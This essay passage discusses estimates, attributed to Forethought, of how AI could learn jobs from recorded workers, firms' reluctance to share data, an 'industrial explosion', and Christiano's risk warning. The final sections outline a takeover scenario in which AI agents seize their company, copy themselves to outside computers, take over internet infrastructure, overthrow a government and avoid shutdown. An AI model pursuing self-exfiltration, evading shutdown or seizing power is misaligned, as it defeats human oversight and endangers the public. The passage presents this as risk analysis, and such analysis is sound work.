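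Forethought rounds this to 300 years, but the unrounded figure is more than eight 40-year careers. If a new employee takes two years to become competent, the recordings contain over 160 times as much experience, so the AI could learn far less efficiently than a person and still become competent. Recording 1,000 occupations would take a million people, and paying each an extra $5,000 would cost $5 billion, which isn't prohibitive.

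The recordings would cover some parts of a job much better than others. An emergency that a typical worker faces once in ten years would appear about 33 times. But no recording would follow anyone for longer than four months, so the AI would see hundreds of hiring decisions and rarely see how the new employee turned out. Recordings of accountants from May to August would miss most of their work on clients' tax returns. A lab could fill some of these gaps by adding older records of how the projects turned out, or by spreading the recordings over a year, which would delay the result.

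Watching also differs from practising, because a recording doesn't show what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Records of past trade talks, for example, don't show how the other side would have answered a different offer. Human apprentices learn by watching, then try things themselves under supervision. An AI would probably need a similar period of supervised practice, which the estimate leaves out.

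Some roles don't have 1,000 people to record. Where only one person does a job, Forethought expects the AI to shadow that person as an apprentice would, which takes longer.

### Companies that refuse to share

The estimate's least realistic assumption is that everyone cooperates. Many companies depend on knowledge their competitors lack. If they share that knowledge with an AI company, it may end up in a product those competitors can buy. Forethought accepts that refusing to share is the strong default today, and that AI companies win business customers by promising never to train on their data.

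Forethought suggests two ways an AI company could persuade a firm to share its knowledge. The AI company could offer more than the firm's expected future profits, perhaps in its own shares, because its model could use the knowledge across the whole economy, making it worth more to the AI company than to the firm. Alternatively, the AI company could train a version of its AI on the firm's records that only the firm could use. Forethought finds this more convincing because the firm keeps its advantage over competitors.

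Whether a firm can hold out depends largely on how many others have similar knowledge. Suppose ten insurers have comparable records and an AI company needs records from only three. Each insurer knows that its records will be worth little once three others have sold, so it has a reason to sell early. TSMC is in a much stronger position because it makes most of the world's most advanced chips, and nobody else could sell an AI company the same experience. Forethought also argues that once one company in a competitive industry adopts AI, the others can't resist for long, but that argument is weak for TSMC and weaker still for governments.

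Exclusive versions avoid this fight but give the AI less to learn from. An insurer with 20 claims assessors would supply fewer than seven years of experience in four months, compared with 333 from the pooled recordings. If a person needs about two years of experience, that would be enough for a learner as efficient as a person, but one that needs ten times as much would need the pooled data, which would easily be enough. So the less companies share, the more important it is that automated researchers reach something close to human efficiency.

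Forethought mentions further obstacles, including executives who want to keep running their own businesses, employees who resist being replaced, and legal limits on using customers' data. Overall, it guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion. Many employers would have to agree to deals, record their staff and test the results in that year, so businesses would have to move much faster than usual. Strong competition could speed them up, but there is no close precedent for estimating by how much.

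### Whether skill at research is enough

If Greenblatt is right that AI could transform the world through chips, factories and robots without much skill at politics, it wouldn't need to learn most other jobs either. In the Dwarkesh interview, he said it would also need to be able to operate the robots and develop new AI. The factories and robots could then produce more computing power to run more AI, which could build more factories. He calls this an "industrial explosion".

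Dwarkesh Patel gave a reason to think the robots may arrive sooner than it seems. People can already do quite a lot with robots they control remotely, which suggests that the main thing missing is an AI to control them.

This argument greatly shortens the list of jobs that AI must learn, but some of the hardest remain, such as running a chip factory, which depends on experience that TSMC could refuse to sell. Some political and business work remains too, because somebody has to obtain land, electricity and permits, but people could do it. AI companies already employ lawyers and salespeople, and a company with much better chips to sell wouldn't need unusually persuasive ones.

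The last item on Greenblatt's list, being good at developing AIs for new fields with whatever data is available, may be the most important because it offers a way to learn the remaining jobs. If this works, the AI's early weakness at business or politics won't last. Otherwise, people will still have to do those jobs, but the industrial explosion won't necessarily stop.

### Christiano's warning

In the November interview with Patel, Paul Christiano warned that people might be unable to compete with a system trained wholly in a data centre. His warning was more about danger than employment. He expects superintelligence to be good at learning from real-world experience, and doubts that people could control it. Christiano recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen.

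The process Christiano worries about starts with AI research. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an account in which the amount and quality of research labour both rise quickly as AI does more of the work. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) outlines how a large group of AI agents inside a company could then take control of it and copy itself to outside computers. Billions of copies could then take over the infrastructure of the internet and finally overthrow the US government. Christiano puts the risk of an AI takeover in the next year closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent, and significantly above 10 per cent if developers go ahead at full speed.

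The early steps of this scenario rely on skills that an AI can learn well in a data centre. It can practise writing software, finding security flaws and coordinating many copies of itself on the company's own computers, which are a real setting for all three. Overthrowing a government would be harder to practise because it would involve soldiers, officials and a frightened public, and no simulator can check in advance how they would behave. If the first attempt failed, there might not be time for a second.

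A system that had got that far would also face fewer obstacles than a law-abiding company. It could read an insurer's records without the insurer's consent and watch millions of people at work through their computers and phones. In the Asterisk conversation with Narayanan, Cotra said the transfer most relevant to her concerns was to surviving in the wild, making money and avoiding shutdown. A company could test some of these abilities in isolation, but it couldn't safely run the full test.
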